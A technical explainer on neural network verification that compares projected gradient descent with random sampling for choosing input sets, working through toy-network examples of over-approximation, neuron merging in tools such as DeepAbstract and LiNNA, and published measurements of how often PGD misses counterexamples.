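# Choosing input sets for neural network verification with projected gradient descent

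## What is being verified, and how does projected gradient descent look for a violation?

Neural network verification proves statements about what a trained network does on every input in some range. Testing cannot give this guarantee because it covers only the inputs tried. Proofs take a lot of computation, so many verifiers first simplify the network or the range of inputs. To judge how far they can simplify, they often run the network on a few chosen inputs. A verifier can draw these inputs at random or take them from an adversarial attack, which is a search for inputs on which a network fails. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack.

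### Networks and verification queries

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result, except the output layer, which has no activation function. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each value in a layer belongs to a neuron, and the neurons between the input and output are called hidden neurons.

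If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. Verification is difficult because 300 hidden neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations. The problem is NP-complete (König, 2025, *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*), so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a verification query as a triple (P, N, Q), where P is a condition on the inputs, N is the network, and Q is the property its outputs should have. Verification means checking whether N satisfies Q on every input that P allows. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions and recommends the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for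 doing nothing should stay below 1,500.

A counterexample is an input that P allows and on which the network violates Q. A query is SAT if it has a counterexample and UNSAT if it doesn't. These labels come from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if it has a solution. Here the formula is "P holds and Q fails", so UNSAT is the desired result, which can confuse newcomers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition writes its specification files in this negated form, so that each file describes a counterexample.

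Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified input x, for a small radius ε, if it assigns the same class to every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. These x′ form an L-infinity ball, which is a box centred at x with sides of length 2ε.

### Proofs and over-approximations

PGD can establish SAT but never UNSAT. A counterexample proves SAT because anyone can run the network on that input and check that it violates Q. If the search ends without one, the query stays open, because PGD has shown only that the inputs it visited satisfy Q, and a box contains infinitely many others.

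A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many verifiers keep soundness but give up completeness for speed. They do this by over-approximation, which replaces the network with something simpler that includes every behaviour of the original. If the simpler object satisfies Q, so does the network, but if it violates Q, the violation may be real or a product of the simplification.

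One can over-approximate by shrinking the network itself or by enclosing the values that its neurons take. A toy network from Zhao and colleagues is small enough to try both. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. With a ReLU on each of its three hidden neurons it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2)
h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 4x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

and then the outputs

z₁ = h₁ + 4h₃ + 1
z₂ = 3h₁ + h₂.

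A verifier merges neurons to shrink the network. Suppose that only z₂ matters. The single neuron h = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) is at least as large as both h₁ and h₂ everywhere in the box, so 4h is at least as large as z₂, and any upper bound proved for 4h also holds for z₂. This bound is loose, because the largest value of z₂ is 12, at the input (1, 0), where 4h reaches 20. The property "z₂ is below 13" therefore holds for the original network but fails for the merged, or abstract, network. The input (1, 0) is then called a spurious counterexample because it violates the property only on the abstract network.

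Box propagation computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, without changing the network. A weighted sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end, and largest when these are reversed. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the toy network, the sum inside h₁ ranges from 0 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 to 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The sum inside h₂ ranges from −4 to 3, which the ReLU cuts to [0, 3], and h₃ also lies in [0, 3]. These intervals give bounds of [1, 16] for z₁ and [0, 12] for z₂.

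Now let Q be "z₁ is greater than z₂". Q holds on the whole box, where z₁ exceeds z₂ by at least 1, but the intervals can't prove it because they overlap and allow z₁ to be as much as 11 below z₂. Each output interval is exact here, so the error comes entirely from treating z₁ and z₂ as if they varied independently. Albarghouthi shows the same weakness in a network that computes x − x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval calculation returns [−1, 1].

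Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. The ReLUs for h₁ and h₃ are always on, so they are already linear. For a ReLU whose input z can have either sign, the verifier bounds the function above and below with straight lines; the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). For h₂ this gives h₂ ≤ 3(z + 4)/7, with z = 3x₁ − 4x₂. Substituting this bound shows that z₁ − z₂ is at least (33x₁ + 12x₂ − 5)/7, and hence at least −5/7, which is much tighter than −11 but still not a proof.

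The verifier can close the last gap by splitting the problem into two cases. When h₂ is on, z₁ − z₂ equals 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1, and when h₂ is off, it equals 6x₁ + 1. Both are at least 1, so the query is UNSAT. Repeating such splits until every case is settled is called branch and bound, and verifiers that use it can be complete. König describes relaxations as supplying the lower bounds on the quantity in question and attacks as supplying the upper bounds.

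### How projected gradient descent works

PGD looks for a counterexample by increasing a loss J, a number that the network's output determines and that grows as the output gets closer to violating Q. The procedure below follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), with the stopping rule that a verifier would use.

1. Pick a random starting point x in the allowed box.
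2. Compute the gradient of J at x, that is, how fast J changes with each input. One backward pass through the network gives all of these derivatives together.
3. Replace x with x′ = clip(x + α · sign(∇J(x))). The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every input moves up or down by the step size α, or stays put if its derivative is zero. The clip function returns any input that has left the box to the nearest edge.
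4. Stop if the new point violates Q. Otherwise repeat from the second item, up to m steps.
5. If no step has produced a violation, start again from a new random point, up to n times.

The two counts, m and n, determine how much computation the attack takes. Zhao and colleagues used 10 steps and 10 restarts, so each attack evaluated about 100 points. They set α to a quarter of the width of the box. They started from the centre plus Gaussian noise, whereas Mądry and colleagues drew the start uniformly.

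The use of the sign comes from an earlier, simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced. The method treats the loss as linear near x. Within the box, each input can change by up to ε independently of the others, so a linear loss increases most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction that raises it. The method takes that one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)), and stops. It is PGD with a single step of length ε and no random start. For a linear classifier, the result is exactly the worst point in the box. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

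### Turning a query into an attack

PGD comes from image classification, where the region is a ball of one fixed radius and the loss measures classification error. A general query has neither, so Zhao and colleagues convert it in two steps when P gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each input.

The first step converts the box into a centre, (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2, and a radius, (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2, for each input, and clipping is then applied to each input separately. If one input ranges over [0, 1] and another over [0.5, 1], the centre is (0.5, 0.75) and the radii are 0.5 and 0.25.

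The second move writes Q as a list of requirements, each of which says that some output yᵢ exceeds a constant cᵢ. The margin of a requirement is max(yᵢ − cᵢ, 0), and the loss is minus the product of all the margins:

J(x) = −∏ max(yᵢ − cᵢ, 0).

J is negative while every requirement holds and reaches 0 as soon as one fails, so maximising J amounts to searching for a counterexample. The gradient gives the most weight to the requirement with the smallest margin, which directs the search towards the part of Q that is closest to failing. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expresses robustness through the smallest margin alone, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. An attack tries to reduce that gap to zero.

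We can use the toy network again. Let Q be "z₂ is below 11", which is false because z₂ reaches 12. In the required form, Q is −z₂ > −11, so the margin is max(11 − z₂, 0) and J is its negative. The box has width 1 in each direction, and α is a quarter of that, or 0.25. Suppose the random start is (0.55, 0.45).

| Point (x₁, x₂) | z₂ | J | Gradient of J | Point after the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
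| (0.55, 0.45) | 4.95 | −6.05 | (3, −6) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| (0.80, 0.20) | 8.80 | −2.20 | (6, −10) | (1.05, −0.05) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 12 | 0 | | | |

The gradient changes between the rows because h₂ is off at the first point and on at the second. The attack finds a counterexample after two steps. The fast gradient sign method finds the same one in a single step, since a step of 0.5 from the centre (0.5, 0.5) also ends at (1, 0). The inputs that violate this property form a triangle in that corner with 1/120 of the box's area, so uniform random sampling would need 120 draws on average to find one.

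The attack fails from the same starting point if we change the property Q slightly, to "h₂ is below 2". At that point h₂ is off, so small changes to the inputs leave it at zero. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and PGD does not move, however many steps it has. The same happens from every start in the 62.5% of the box where h₂ is off. Random restarts make this failure unlikely, since the chance that ten uniform starts all land in that part is below 1%.

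### What an attack can miss

On real networks, the evidence mostly favours PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that gradient methods are unlikely to find much better points than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could exist.

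Zhou and colleagues built networks in which such isolated points do exist. They trained 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to misclassify one preselected point near the edge of each of ten boxes and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked every box with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured it, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was less than 0.001, in boxes with radii of 0.5 and 0.2. These networks are artificial, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces violations that are so hard to find. But they show that a box can contain a violation even when five million gradient steps fail to find one. They also exposed errors in three established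 verifiers, which declared some of these boxes free of counterexamples; a verifier's code can be unsound even when its algorithm is sound.

Current tools both search for violations and try to prove that none exist. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that it answered SAT (violation found) on 1,007 instances and UNSAT (property proved) on 544, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered SAT on 1,182 and UNSAT on 1,982. A plain attack therefore came fairly close to the best tool at finding violations, and the large difference was in the proofs. Another entrant, NNV, starts with a fixed number of simulated samples instead of PGD and computes enclosures only if none of the samples violates the property.

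Both tools search early only to end the query quickly, but chosen inputs can also help with the proof itself. Authors use the term "input set" for two different things. It can mean the input region that P describes, usually a box with infinitely many points, about which the verifier must prove something. It can also mean a finite set of points on which the verifier only runs the network. An indicator set is a finite set that the verifier checks after each merge of neurons to judge whether the abstract network has become too coarse. Zhao and colleagues report that an earlier tool filled this set at random. They proposed filling it with points from PGD instead, a method they call attack-guided abstraction.

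A point in such a set need not be a counterexample to the original query, and if the query is UNSAT, it cannot be one. It is useful for what it shows about the simplification, for example that one more merge would create a spurious counterexample that the verifier would later have to do extra work to remove. The question is whether points found by attack are more useful to the verifier for this purpose than points drawn at random.

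## What do verifiers use sample inputs for, and can a poor sample make a proof wrong?

Verifiers run networks on chosen inputs for at least five purposes, and the effect of a poor choice depends on the purpose. Often the verifier only takes longer or computes bounds too loose to prove a true property. In some cases, though, it can report that a false property is true.

| Use of the sample | What the sample decides | What a poor sample costs |
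|---|---|---|
| Stopping neuron merges | Whether to merge another pair of neurons | Time. The abstract network is too coarse or larger than necessary, but proofs about it still carry over. |
| Deciding which neurons behave alike | Which neurons can stand in for others | Precision, and also soundness if the verifier measures the error only on the sample |
| Estimating neuron ranges | How far each neuron's value seems to vary | Precision if the estimate only guides the choice of a valid bound; soundness if the verifier uses the estimate as the bound |
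| Placing boxes in training | Where in the input space training tightens the bounds | Precision. Later proofs about the trained network succeed less often. |
| Shrinking or dividing the input region | Where to cut, or which part to search | Time if the verifier still covers the whole region; soundness if it drops a part without a proof |

A poor sample can't make a proof wrong if the verifier uses it only to choose among steps that are all valid. For example, if an indicator set allows one merge too many, the abstract network still includes every behaviour of the original. But the proof can be wrong if the verifier measures something at the sample points and assumes the result holds for the whole region. The simplest case is a neuron's range, which can be too narrow when measured from samples but never too wide, because the neuron does take every sampled value.

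Deciding which neurons behave alike needs a closer look, because here the sample determines the weights of the abstract network.

### Clustering neurons by their values on a sample

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, merge neurons that have similar values on a finite input set X. They treat each hidden layer in turn:

1. Run the network on every input in X and list the values that each neuron takes.
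2. Group the neurons with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that puts similar lists in the same cluster.
3. In each cluster, keep the neuron closest to the centre as the representative and delete the rest.
4. Add the outgoing weights of the deleted neurons to those of the representative. Its incoming weights stay the same.

A binary search sets the number of clusters in each layer, so that the accuracy of the network stays above a chosen threshold.

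Suppose neuron q merges into neuron p. Write W(p) for the list of weights that lead from p to the next layer. The last step then sets

W̃(p) = W(p) + W(q).

If p and q both have the value v, the next layer receives W(p)·v + W(q)·v from them before the merge and (W(p) + W(q))·v after it, which is the same amount. So if merged neurons agree exactly on every input in X, the abstract network has the same output as the original on those inputs.

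The guarantee does not extend to other inputs because the argument uses nothing about the values of p and q on them. The toy network from the previous section shows how badly a merge can fail on those inputs. Its neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) and h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) are equal wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, so they agree on (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and any other samples from that line. Merging h₃ into h₁ turns z₁ into 5h₁ + 1 and leaves z₂ = 3h₁ + h₂ unchanged.

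Let Q be "z₁ exceeds z₂ by less than 6". On the merged network, z₁ − z₂ is never more than 5, so a sound verifier would prove Q. But Q is false on the original network, where z₁ is 10 and z₂ is 3 at the input (1, 1), so the proof is valid only for the merged network.

Neurons in real networks rarely agree exactly, and Ashok and colleagues allow for this with an error term. For each neuron they compute ε, the distance between its list of values and the list of its representative. They then show that for inputs in X, the error in one layer is at most the error from the layer before, multiplied by the weights, plus ε:

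|err(ℓ+1)| ≤ |W(ℓ) · err(ℓ)| + ε(ℓ+1).

To prove robustness on a box around an input, Ashok and colleagues run the verifier DeepPoly on the abstract network. DeepPoly computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron. They widen these bounds by ε at each layer, and according to a theorem in their paper, the widened bounds contain those DeepPoly would have found on the original network.

The proof of this theorem has a gap. It assumes that the representative's upper bound plus ε is at least as large as the upper bound of every neuron in the cluster, over the whole box, but ε measures differences only on X. If X contains only (1, 0) in the toy network, all three hidden neurons equal 3 on X, so ε is 0 and all three can merge. With h₁ as the representative, z₂ becomes 4h₁. If each input can move by up to 0.1, h₁ lies between 2.7 and 3.3, so the method places z₂ between 10.8 and 13.2. The original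 network gives 10.4 at (0.9, 0.1), which is below that interval. A larger sample would probably give a larger ε and make such errors rarer, but no finite sample rules them out without a limit on how much the neurons can change between sample points.

The visible drawback in the experiments was a loss of precision. Ashok and colleagues tested 200 MNIST images of handwritten digits on a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons each. On the original network, DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the full procedure succeeded on 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, it succeeded on only 63, and with 19.4% removed, on none. In that last case, DeepPoly could still prove the abstract network robust on 196 images, but the error terms were too large to transfer any of these proofs to the original network.

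Much larger reductions are possible if only test accuracy matters. Ashok and colleagues removed 61.7% of the neurons from a 6×1000 network and lost 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A verifier can use such a reduction only if the error terms also stay small.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, make the replacement more flexible. Their tool, LiNNA, replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several neurons from the same layer, called the basis. Suppose neuron i is close to the sum of αⱼzⱼ over the basis neurons j, for every input in X. LiNNA then deletes neuron i and updates the outgoing weights of each basis neuron:

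W̃(j) = W(j) + αⱼ · W(i).

DeepAbstract's merge is the special case of LiNNA's method with one basis neuron and α = 1. The extra freedom helps when, for example, one neuron always has twice the value of another. Clustering may treat the two as different, but LiNNA can delete one without error by setting α = 2.

LiNNA finds the coefficients by least squares on the values recorded for X. It can choose the basis greedily, by repeatedly deleting the neuron whose removal causes the smallest error, or it can keep the neurons whose values vary most over X. On a 3×100 MNIST network, the greedy method took 47 seconds on average and the second method took 1 second. The second method was only slightly less accurate, and Chau and colleagues recommend it.

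Chau and colleagues also tested whether samples are useful at all, since a tool can compare neurons by their weights instead. They wrote the first implementation of bisimulation, a weight-based method that treats two neurons as equivalent if their biases and all their incoming weights differ by at most a small δ. They also built a weight-based version of LiNNA. On a 5×100 MNIST network, the two sample-based methods, DeepAbstract and the usual LiNNA, generally kept higher test accuracy than the two weight-based ones. The comparison is fairly clean because DeepAbstract and bisimulation both keep one representative per group, and both versions of LiNNA use linear combinations, so the main difference within each pair is whether the method uses samples or weights.

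The other results compare LiNNA directly with bisimulation, so they reflect the benefits of both the sample and linear combinations. On MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while bisimulation could remove at most 55%. On a 3×100 network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy held steady until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons, but with bisimulation it was already falling fast at 40%.

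All of these figures measure accuracy on test images, which resemble the training images that LiNNA used as its sample. A proof must also cover unusual points that no dataset contains. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that comparing weights can give guarantees for any input, while comparing values relies on later inputs being similar to the sample.

Their error analysis has the same limit. Let ε be the largest gap, over all inputs in X, between a deleted neuron and the weighted sum that replaces it. For a ReLU network with L layers, counting the input and output layers, the theorem says that the outputs of the original and abstract networks differ by at most

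b(1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−2)), where a = ‖W‖ + η and b = ‖W‖ε.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, and η limits how much weight the replacements add. The bound grows quickly with depth when a is greater than 1. With three hidden layers and a = 10, it is 1,111 times b. More importantly for a verifier, the theorem's assumption that the gaps stay below ε covers only inputs in X. The result, which Chau and colleagues call an over-approximation guarantee, therefore doesn't apply to a whole box.

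They also checked the errors on new data. After removing 30% of the neurons from a 3×100 MNIST network, they divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training data. The geometric mean of this ratio over 100 images was very small, but the largest ratio for a neuron was sometimes above 1, meaning that its error on a test image exceeded its largest error on the training data. A small average doesn't make the proof valid, because the proof depends on the largest error.

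LiNNA can also restore deleted neurons when the abstract network labels an image differently from the original network. On the 5×100 network, Chau and colleagues deliberately removed too many neurons and then restored 10%, choosing those that differed most from their replacements. The resulting network was more accurate than one reduced to the same size in a single step. This suggests that inputs on which an abstraction fails contain information that the original sample lacks.

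### No test of attacks against random inputs

DeepAbstract and LiNNA typically take their inputs from the training data rather than from attacks or random sampling. Training data show how neurons behave on realistic inputs, which helps if the aim is a smaller network with the same accuracy. They are less informative about behavior near the edges of a particular box, and they may be unavailable. Ashok and colleagues left out ACAS Xu, a widely used set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, partly because its training data are hard to get. An attack or a random sampler needs only the network and the region, which every verification query supplies.

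Neither paper tests inputs from an attack or inputs drawn at random, and I found no later experiment that makes this comparison. *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent* (Mukhopadhyay, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) describes the abstract network with continuous parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent. This searches over possible abstractions, whereas PGD searches over inputs, so the paper does not show whether an attack would choose a better X for clustering neurons.

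### Merging neurons with computed bounds

A verifier can also merge neurons without any sample. Two papers from 2025 do this with a construction from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023). It works layer by layer:

1. Use box propagation to compute an interval for each neuron.
2. Pick a value y and a tolerance δ, and collect the neurons whose whole interval lies between y − δ and y + δ.
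3. Delete these neurons, multiply their intervals by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the biases of the next layer.

The biases become intervals, so the abstract network outputs a set of values for each input. The method is sound because a deleted neuron's value always stays within its interval. The new bias includes whatever the neuron would have contributed to the next layer, so the output set always contains the original network's output.

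For inputs within 0.1 of (1, 0) in the toy network, h₁ and h₃ lie in [2.7, 3.3] and h₂ lies in [2.3, 3.7]. With y = 3 and δ = 0.3, the method deletes h₁ and h₃ but keeps h₂. Then z₂ becomes h₂ + [8.1, 9.9], which lies in [10.4, 13.6]. This interval includes 10.4, which the sample-based bounds excluded.

The two approaches also differ in which neurons they treat as alike. DeepAbstract merges neurons that rise and fall together, while Ladner and Althoff merge neurons that barely change. Two identical neurons that range from 0 to 100 merge perfectly under DeepAbstract, but deleting them and using their intervals instead would usually add a very wide bias. Bound-based merging therefore works best on small regions. In a 6×200 ReLU network with a tolerance of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff kept 55% of the neurons when the radius of the box was 0.005, but only 28% when it was 0.001. At both radii, they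 could still verify every image they could verify with the original network.

A bad tolerance makes verification less precise but still sound. In a 6×200 network with sigmoid activations and a radius of 0.005, a tolerance of 0.1 kept 24% of the neurons, but the proofs succeeded on only 69% of the images. A tolerance of 0.005 kept 42% of the neurons and lost no proofs. The tool normally sets the tolerance automatically, starting with very few neurons and adding more whenever a proof fails, until it reaches the original network.

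A verifier can remove some neurons without changing the network's output in the region being verified. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses computed bounds to find ReLUs that are always off or always on in that region. It deletes the always-off neurons because they output zero, and merges the always-on neurons into a smaller group because they are linear.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use bound-based merging to explain a network's predictions. They look for a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the same predicted class when held fixed, however the other features vary within a given radius. Their algorithm tries to drop one feature at a time, and does so if verifying the abstract network proves that the remaining features are sufficient. Otherwise, it tests the counterexample on the original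 network. If the counterexample is spurious, the algorithm enlarges the abstract network and tries again. This reduced computation time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and 56% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

In the same paper, Bassan and colleagues checked explanations from Anchors, a popular tool that tests features on sampled inputs instead of proving them sufficient. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, compared with two minutes for the proven explanations, but the features it chose were truly sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the GTSRB images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

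*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate that a separate program can check, to guard against errors in the verifier's code. One part proves that the property holds on the abstract network, and the other proves that the abstract network contains every behaviour of the original. The first part uses Marabou, a verifier that already produces proofs. The paper describes two ways to give Marabou the interval biases, one of which turns each bias into an extra input restricted to its interval. For the second part, the checker follows the merges layer by layer and confirms that each new bias includes the contribution of the deleted neurons. Elboher and colleagues have not yet implemented or tested the scheme.

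A verifier could also combine samples with bounds. Ladner and Althoff note that a clustering method like DeepAbstract's could choose which neurons to group, although they use a simpler rule to save time. The verifier would then use the sample only to choose merges, and the computed intervals would account for the error over the whole region. A poor sample would widen the biases and make more proofs fail, but it could no longer make a false property look true.

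## Why would gradient search find more informative inputs than random sampling?

For a verifier that simplifies a network, an input is informative if the simplified network is likely to violate the property there. Such inputs usually lie near an extreme, where an output or a hidden neuron comes close to its largest or smallest value in the region. An over-approximation adds slack to the true output, and the simplified network violates the property wherever the slack exceeds the margin by which the original satisfies it. If the slack were the same everywhere, the first violation would appear where the margin is smallest, at an extreme of the output. The slack varies in practice, so this is only a tendency. Unlike an attack on the original network, an attack on the simplified network takes the slack into account.

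In the toy network, merging h₁ and h₂ replaced z₂ with the upper bound 4h, where h = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2). Both z₂ and 4h are largest at (1, 0), where z₂ is 12 and 4h is 20. Let Q be the property "z₂ is below 19". The merged network violates Q only in a triangle at that corner, which covers 1/192 of the box's area, so uniform sampling needs 192 draws on average to find a violation. A single signed-gradient step of 0.5 from the centre of the box reaches the corner.

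SobolBox, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition, uses the same idea. It is based on the assumption that violations most likely lie near the optima of the outputs. It starts with points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a box more evenly than independent random draws, and then runs optimisers from the most promising ones.

### The linear case

The advantage of gradients is easiest to calculate for a linear function, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose each of the d inputs can move by up to ε from the centre of the box, and write δᵢ for the movement of input i. The output changes by w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d. The gradient is the list of weights, so a single sign step of size ε from the centre makes each term as large as it can be, ε|wᵢ|. Therefore

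largest change = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

A uniform sample draws each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ then has mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The variances of independent terms add up, so across samples

standard deviation of the change = ε√((w₁² + … + w_d²)/3).

If all the weights have the same size w, the largest change is εwd and the standard deviation under random sampling is εw√(d/3), which is 1/√(3d) of the largest change. The largest change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, but the standard deviation grows only with √d because most of the positive and negative terms in a random sample cancel.

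An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the standard deviation of the change from a random sample is 1/√2352, or 0.0206, of the largest change. The change is a sum of so many terms that it is close to normally distributed, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 samples therefore reaches about 3.24 × 0.0206, or 7%, of the largest change.

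With 5 inputs the fraction is 0.258, and the same calculation would give 84%. That is too high, because a sum of five terms has thinner tails than a normal distribution. An exact calculation uses t, the sum of the five inputs' distances from their best values, each as a fraction of the interval's width 2ε. The change is then 1 − 2t/5 of the maximum. For s up to 1, the probability that t is below s is s⁵/120, the volume of a corner cut from a five-dimensional cube. The smallest t among 1,000 samples averages about 0.918 × (120/1000)^(1/5), or 0.60, where 0.918 is the gamma function at 1.2. The best sample therefore reaches 1 − 2 × 0.60/5, or 76%, of the largest change.

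| Number of inputs | Best of 1,000 samples | Best of 1,000,000 samples | One sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| 784 | 7% | 10% | 100% |

With 784 inputs, drawing more samples barely helps, because the probability that a uniform sample reaches even half of the largest change is below 10⁻¹²⁷.

Random sampling does better if it draws only corners of the box, because each input then moves by the full ε. With 5 inputs there are 32 corners, so 1,000 draws almost certainly include the best one. But with 784 inputs, the best of 1,000 random corners reaches only about 12% of the maximum.

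These figures assume equal weights. In general, they depend on the effective number of inputs, (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)² / (w₁² + … + w_d²). If only 5 of 784 weights are nonzero, and those 5 are equal, the effective number is 5 and random sampling does as well as in a five-input network.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a weighted sum has d inputs and its weights have average size m, a sign step of size ε changes the output by εmd, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. They also pointed out that zero-mean random noise has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum. In theory, gradient search should therefore have a large advantage over random sampling on images and a much smaller one on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only five inputs.

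### Where the argument weakens

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula for the largest change is exact if no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the box. In a larger box, the gradient at one point can poorly predict how the output changes elsewhere.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

g(x) = ReLU(−x) + 20 · ReLU(x − 0.9).

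The function g has its highest peak, 2, at x = 1 and a lower peak, 1, at x = −1. PGD climbs to the lower peak from every start below 0 and doesn't move from starts between 0 and 0.9, where the gradient is zero. It reaches the higher peak only from the 5% of starts above 0.9, so ten restarts find a value above 1 with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With ten steps each, these restarts evaluate about 100 points. A hundred uniform samples find a value above 1 with probability 92%, because g exceeds 1 on 2.5% of the interval. Random sampling does better here because the samples cover the range of a single input well, while most gradients are zero or point toward the lower peak.

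*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes this failure in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of a counterexample is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it. If the basins of all the counterexamples fill a share p of the box, n random restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, 50 restarts all fail only 0.5% of the time if p is 10%, but 1,000 restarts all fail 99.9% of the time if p is one in a million. Restarts correct for an unlucky starting point, but help little if gradients lead away from the violation almost everywhere.

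Restarts don't guarantee varied points either. With the step size Zhao and colleagues used, a run reaches a corner within four steps if the gradient's signs stay the same, and any further steps evaluate that corner again. All the restarts can end at the same corner, as they do when PGD maximises z₂ in the toy network.

A run can also go back and forth. If a function of one input has a peak inside the box and the current point is less than one step from it, the next step overshoots the peak and the following step returns to the starting point. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes ending a run when it enters such a cycle. For these reasons, 100 points from ten attacks can cover much less of a box than 100 independent samples, which is a drawback if the simplified network fails in several separate places.

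### How often PGD misses a violation

To measure how often PGD fails, researchers need another way to find the violations it misses. For small networks, a complete verifier can do this. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* presents one that translates the network into an optimisation problem, with a variable for each undecided ReLU that is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. For four MNIST networks with the same architecture, the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample for every test image. Each network was trained to be robust to the radius in the first column below. The middle two columns give percentages of all test images, leaving out those that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

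| Radius | Images with a counterexample | Images where PGD found one | Share that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.49% | 2.22% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 6.45% | 5.31% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14.39% | 11.30% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 22.85% | 13.09% | 43% |

On two CIFAR-10 networks, where the verifier ran out of time on a few images, PGD missed at least 15% on one and 18% on the other. It missed most often on images whose nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the box. When a counterexample is much nearer the centre, violations usually fill more of the box and have larger basins. According to the paper, someone could exploit this by training a network whose counterexamples all lie near the edge, so that it would appear robust when tested with PGD.

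Other attacks can show what PGD misses on networks that are too large for an exact answer. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built one that does not climb the loss. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and inside a single region, finding the misclassified input nearest to a given image is a convex problem, which a solver can handle efficiently. The attack uses this as follows:

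1. Take the nearest training image from another class, and search along the line from it to the target image for a misclassified point as close to the target as possible.
2. Draw a random point near the best one found so far, with a bias towards the target.
3. Solve the convex problem in the linear region that contains this point.
4. Keep the solution if it is closer to the target, and return to the second step until the attack has tried 400 or 500 regions.

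The most striking result came from an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 images, allowing perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2.0. Its accuracy was 81.2% under PGD with one start, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 3.2% under the new attack. Even with 10,000 restarts, PGD failed to find a counterexample for more than half of the images that had one.

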